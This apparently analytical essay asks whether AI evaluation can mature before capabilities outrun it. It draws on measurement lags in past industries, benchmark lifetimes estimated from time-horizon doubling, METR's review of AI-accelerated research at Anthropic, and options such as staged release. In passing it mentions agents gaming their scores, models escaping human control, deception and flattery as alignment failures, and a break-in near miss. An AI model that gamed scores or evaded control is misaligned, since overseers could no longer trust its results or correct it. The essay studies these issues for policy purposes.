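In one case, new rules took only five weeks. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Exchanges already recorded every price, so the regulator only had to choose a limit. The speed of the response doesn't prove that the rules were good, and at first they covered only some shares.

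Weidinger and colleagues draw lessons from several industries but don't calculate any lags. They want measures that track performance in real use, repeated refinement of those measures, and institutions to run the tests. Their account of cars goes from the growth of traffic in the early twentieth century to a federal safety law in 1966, which implies a wait of about half a century for the law alone. They also point out that testing needs funding. Running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

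Microsoft commissioned eight case studies in 2025, including the one on medicines by Benamouzig and Carpenter. The others covered aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience and nuclear energy. They don't count years either. The eight studies found that every testing system trades safety against other aims such as efficiency and innovation. Strict tests before sale, as in aviation and nuclear energy, often followed well-documented failures. Such tests give strong assurance but adapt slowly.

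In Microsoft's closing podcast on the case studies, its policy director Amanda Craig Deckard said that early choices about testing were sometimes hard to reverse. Drug regulators put most of their effort into tests before sale, and the studies they require afterwards don't always happen. Software companies rely more on outside researchers to find flaws in products already in use, and some pay for the reports. If early choices are hard to reverse, a government that rushes to adopt a poor measure could delay a good one. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how governments regulate it, though independent experts wrote the studies.

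Neither comparison can provide a base rate, but both help explain why the lags differ so much. The reasons Microsoft lists include the type of technology, the kind of risk and the maturity of the science.

### What the quick cases had in common

Four features seem to go with a short lag.

| Case | Lag in years | Stable product | Frequent, visible harm | Reference standard | No adaptive opponent |
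|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boilers | 44 | Mostly | Yes | From 1852 | Yes |
| X-rays | 61 | Yes | Burns, but not cancer | From 1928 | Yes |
| Medicines | 70 | Yes | Varies by drug | No | Yes |
| Aircraft | 79 | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | 6+ | No | Injuries, but not deaths | No | Yes |
| Software | 71+ | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 31+ | No | Often hidden | No | No |

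Insulin is the only case that had all four features almost from the start. Visible harm isn't enough by itself, since boiler explosions killed people for decades before Congress settled on a test. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, especially when the person choosing the features already knows the lags. The reference standard is also nearly one of the milestones, so we would expect it to go with faster progress anyway.

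Comparisons within one technology are better evidence, since the industry and the period stay roughly the same. It took two years to learn to measure insulin's strength and 70 to measure its long-term benefit. For jets, measuring cabin fatigue took four years and measuring the overall rate of system failures took 46. Modest claims about software took 36 years to measure, and the strictest still can't be measured. In all three pairs, the measurement that took less time was of something that happened more often or showed up sooner.

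Waiting for visible harm makes problems harder to fix. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the Collingridge dilemma: people understand a technology's safety best once it is in wide use, when it has become harder to change.

The evidence on adaptive opponents is the thinnest, because only cybersecurity, of the eight cases, has them. Its measurements are still unfinished after 31 years, but measurements for boilers, X-rays, medicines and aircraft were also unfinished after that long, even though no opponent was trying to defeat the tests.

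## Can AI evaluation mature before capabilities outrun it?

Capabilities outrun evaluation when AI models reach the top of the best available test before anyone has built and checked a replacement. By this definition, it has already happened at least once. In May 2026, METR warned that its time horizons were unreliable above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR did not publish results from longer tasks until 20 November, so the best-known measure of AI capability was unreliable at the high end for about six months.

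METR could still judge, from past trends and a little information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Testers can also catch up, as METR did in November. The important questions are how often they fall behind and for how long, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of both.

### How long a test lasts

A test of this kind wears out when the best model's time horizon reaches the longest tasks in it. If horizons double every *D* months, the best model's horizon is *a* when the test comes out, and the longest tasks take people a time *b*, the test lasts

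*L* = *D* × log₂(*b*/*a*).

The logarithm is the number of times *a* has to double to reach *b*. If the best model starts at one hour and the longest tasks take 16 hours, that is four doublings. METR estimated in November 2026 that each doubling takes 3.6 months, and at that rate the test lasts 14.4 months.

| Longest task compared with the best model's horizon | Doublings | Life at 3.6 months per doubling | Life at 7 months per doubling |
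|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as long | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 16 times as long | 4 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 256 times as long | 8 | 29 months | 56 months |

The last column uses the rate that METR first reported, in March 2025. Longer tasks help only to a limited extent, because making the longest task twice as long adds only one doubling.

At the current rate, the time horizon would double about 33 times in ten years. Starting from the 27 hours that the best public models have reached, it would grow to more than 100 million years of full-time work. Nobody could set such a task, so either the trend will slow or the time horizon will stop being a useful scale long before then. In a decade at this pace, models would outgrow about eight successive tests, each covering a 16-fold range of task lengths.

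The formula is fairly robust to errors in the data. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time varied by less than 10% across different analyses, which would change the life of a 16-fold test by at most a month and a half. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that would shift the date when a test wears out by about four months. But doublings are not all equally hard, so models may get through some stretches of a test faster than others.

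### How long a replacement takes

METR published its first set of tasks in March 2025 and its second in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those that people had timed fell from six to five. By METR's estimate of the doubling time, models' time horizons grew about fivefold in those ten months. The second set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

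If the next replacement also takes ten months, horizons will grow almost sevenfold from 27 hours while METR builds it. The new test would be out of date at release unless its longest tasks took more than 185 hours, or over four and a half working weeks. For the test to last another 14.4 months, they would have to take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The hours grow in proportion to task length, so if tasks keep lengthening at the current pace, the cost of 50 tasks would grow tenfold every year.

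Money can't solve the whole problem, because one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 months to finish a 2,500-hour task. If the current trend continues, time horizons will reach that length in about two years. From then on, timing a single task would take as long as a test covering a 16-fold range of task lengths stays useful. Testers can rely more on expert estimates or, like Epoch AI, use scales that don't require human completion times. Both options weaken the link to human work that makes the time horizon easy to understand.

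A field of measurement can mature even if each of its tests eventually stops being useful. A drug company has to run a new clinical trial for its next drug, but the method of designing trials that other people would trust has matured. AI evaluation could mature in the same way if testers agreed on how to build, calibrate and check new tests, and could do so quickly enough to keep up with AI capabilities.

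### Advantages that earlier testers lacked

One reason for optimism is that AI evaluators start much further ahead than their predecessors did. Austin Bradford Hill had to teach British doctors why they needed a fair comparison group, while AI researchers can borrow confidence intervals, randomisation and psychologists' theory of test scores. They can also repeat an attack on a simulated network a dozen times, whereas the engineers at Farnborough tested a single complete Comet airliner in their water tank.

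Governments also moved early on AI. Jake Taylor helped set up the American government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. By contrast, drugs had been on general sale for decades before American officials could demand any safety data.

Good statistics and tests that are easy to run and repeat are weaker advantages than they look, because software engineers have had both since the 1970s and still can't show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Cybersecurity had institutions early, but its analysts still disagree about severity scores.

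The scale of use is a more distinctive advantage. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a model, they will have three billion within a month. If none of them fails, that is enough under the zero-failure rule to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. But this works only if someone would notice every failure, and a conversation that helped a criminal looks like any other until the crime is discovered.

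The other new advantage is that AI can do some of the work of evaluation, such as helping to write its own tests. No earlier technology could do this, so if AI is an exception to the historical record, this is probably why.

### Can AI do the evaluating?

The best results so far come from problems that people already knew how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, such as deception and flattery of users, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

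The result is impressive, but each of the ten failures came with a score for the agents to improve. The experiment is evidence that AI can fix a problem quickly once a good measure exists, which makes good measures more valuable, though it doesn't show that AI can produce them. An agent could also game the score, as makers of diesel cars did with emissions tests.

Deciding what is worth measuring takes judgement, and AI models have done much worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near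 chance and another scored below it. With so few pairs, these differences could be luck, but there is no sign of rapid improvement.

METR has tested more directly whether AI can design evaluations. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Another year of such progress could produce evaluations that METR wants to use. But Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check, so it may be hard to tell when that happens.

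AI can also help people build tests faster. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

AI assistance would help people who build tests, but it would also help people who build models. It helps evaluation catch up only if it speeds up evaluation more than everything else, and for now it probably speeds up model building more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. A computer can also check much of the work of building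 models, but much of evaluation consists of deciding whether the computer is checking the right thing.

### A moving product and a missing control group

AI shares several features with past technologies whose measurement was slow to mature. Taylor describes frontier AI as a process that "ships every six months". At that pace, by the end of a two-year study of how a model affects its users, the model would be four generations old. Evaluators could still learn from the study if they knew which findings carry over to newer models, but they would have to establish that separately.

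AI evaluators also lack an agreed outcome to check their tests against, whereas researchers in the streptomycin trial could count deaths. If a safety test rated one model ten times as likely as another to escape human control, researchers would need to observe escapes to find out whether the rating was right, and nobody wants those escapes to happen. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in are a possible but unproven substitute.

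AI can undermine the experiments meant to measure it. METR had been running a trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It described its data as only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up from AI had grown.

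Doctors have a similar problem once a drug becomes standard treatment, and they handle it by comparing a new drug with the old one. METR's pilot did the same, since everyone in it had an AI model and only the version differed. This makes the comparison workable again, but it measures how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6 at one task, not how much faster AI makes research overall.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

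Faster AI research would make every test obsolete sooner, and the most detailed evidence on the pace of that research comes from one company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of new models there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked the equivalent of two and a half people full-time for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

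METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
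| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

According to METR, the lower figure in the last row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

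Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible. A company that shared nothing would also have avoided this criticism. But a result that only one team can examine doesn't meet the standard of a reproducible method, however careful the team was.

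The estimate is also almost exactly at the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

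In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two, so Anthropic ends up making that decision itself.

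Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress would require researchers to become far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods, and only the methods have sped up, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

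The agreement between ten and twelve offers only limited reassurance, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. But the argument is right about the direction of the effect, since speeding up one input can't speed up the whole process by as much.

If horizons started doubling twice as fast as they do now, a test that lasts 14.4 months would last 7.2. Today's figure shouldn't be halved, though, because METR's 3.6-month doubling time comes from recent models and already includes any acceleration that had reached the public by November.

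### How far to trust any schedule

All of these calculations extend a trend, and forecasters have a mixed record with AI trends. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people chosen for their strong records on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

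Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low by 12.6 points for a test of simple computer use and by 20 points for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025.

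Specialists also misjudged the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Recent extrapolations have therefore mostly underestimated progress, and a cautious planner should expect a test to saturate sooner than the formula predicts. But 18 months is a short record, and progress in that period was unusually fast. Naam argues that extrapolations now overestimate progress on real work, and that OpenAI's internal task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If so, tests may saturate on schedule while the abilities they are meant to measure arrive later. That would give society more time, but it would also mean the tests were poor predictors.

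Nobody has scored forecasts of how quickly evaluation will mature. European standards bodies missed their deadline for high-risk AI, which is the only deadline with a clear result. If capabilities tend to arrive early and standards late, standards will lag capabilities by more than their schedules suggest.

The base rate implies about a one-in-eight chance that AI evaluation will mature within ten years. The new advantages are a reason to raise that estimate despite the pace of change, which is a reason to lower it, but neither seems strong enough to change it much for a general measure of whether AI is safe. Narrow measurements are much more likely to mature that soon. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a defined type of network has a clear outcome and takes hours, so it resembles the Comet's cabin fatigue tests, which matured in four years.

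### Who thinks the gap can close

Taylor (2026) is among the more optimistic and offers the most concrete plan. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* compares AI evaluation with chip making. A factory that measures a wafer after every step can learn which step went wrong, whereas a test of the finished wafer shows only that it failed. Most testing of frontier AI happens after the model is built. Taylor wants government evaluators to work inside AI companies while they are building a model, and regrets that the 2023 team had neither the money nor the access to do so.

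Taylor's plan would also require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to publish a set of standard evaluations alongside its classified ones, and federal agencies to buy AI systems only with evidence from those tests. The purchasing rule has a good precedent. NIST has validated cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits that scheme with creating a market for trustworthy ones. The government could also adopt the rule without waiting for a new law on AI safety, although the rule couldn't stop a company from selling to other buyers.

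The weak point of Taylor's proposal is publishing the tests. To the objection that this would help adversaries, Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public. But those algorithms can be public because their keys stay secret. In an AI test, the questions themselves have to stay secret, because a company that has seen them can train on them. CAISI could withhold most of its tasks, as METR does, but that would make its results harder to reproduce, as it does for METR. Taylor also runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and so has a stake in how the government buys AI.

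Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. It would test models that the companies volunteer, up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured, though it would provide steady funding.

Others emphasize the shortfall more. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing and of the way the United States governs new risks. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

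### Acting before the measurements are ready

Governments and companies can reduce risk without a mature measurement. One option is a safety margin, like the extra pressure in a boiler test, but a margin for AI has to cover growth as well as error. Suppose a regulator wants to act before any model reaches a time horizon of 100 hours, and needs six months to respond. In six months horizons grow about 3.2-fold, and the measurement may be too low by a factor of 2.3. The regulator would therefore have to act when the measured horizon reached

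100 / (3.2 × 2.3) ≈ 14 hours.

METR's figure for the best public models is already nearly twice that. If the measurement were accurate, the rule would take effect about ten months before any model reached 100 hours, and companies would object to losing that time. A margin also protects against error only when evaluators are measuring the right thing. The Comet's cabin had a generous margin for strength, but that didn't show how well it would resist fatigue.

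The second option is staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users, looks for harm and then expands access. After *n* uses without an incident, the zero-failure rule puts the incident rate below about 3/*n*. Whatever *n* was, the company can then expect at most about 30 incidents in the next stage if it has ten times as many uses, or about six if it has twice as many.

That works well for frequent, moderate harms that people report quickly. It offers little protection if a single incident would be catastrophic, or if the harm takes years to appear, as X-ray cancers did. It also can't prevent harm that happens before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

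The third option is to slow development down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a form of staged release inside the company.

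The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in a December response that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The postponement is probably shorter than the delay partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and such forecasts have been unreliable. It also doesn't count any benefit from better security.

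A delay of two or three days gives evaluators about 2% of the time it takes horizons to double. Even six weeks is less than a third of the five months that experts spent building the UK institute's hardest simulated network. A one-off delay also keeps only the current test useful for longer, and only by the length of the delay. A lasting slowdown would help far more. If horizons took 7.2 months to double instead of 3.6, every later test would last twice as long, but one company can't achieve that while its competitors continue at the same pace.
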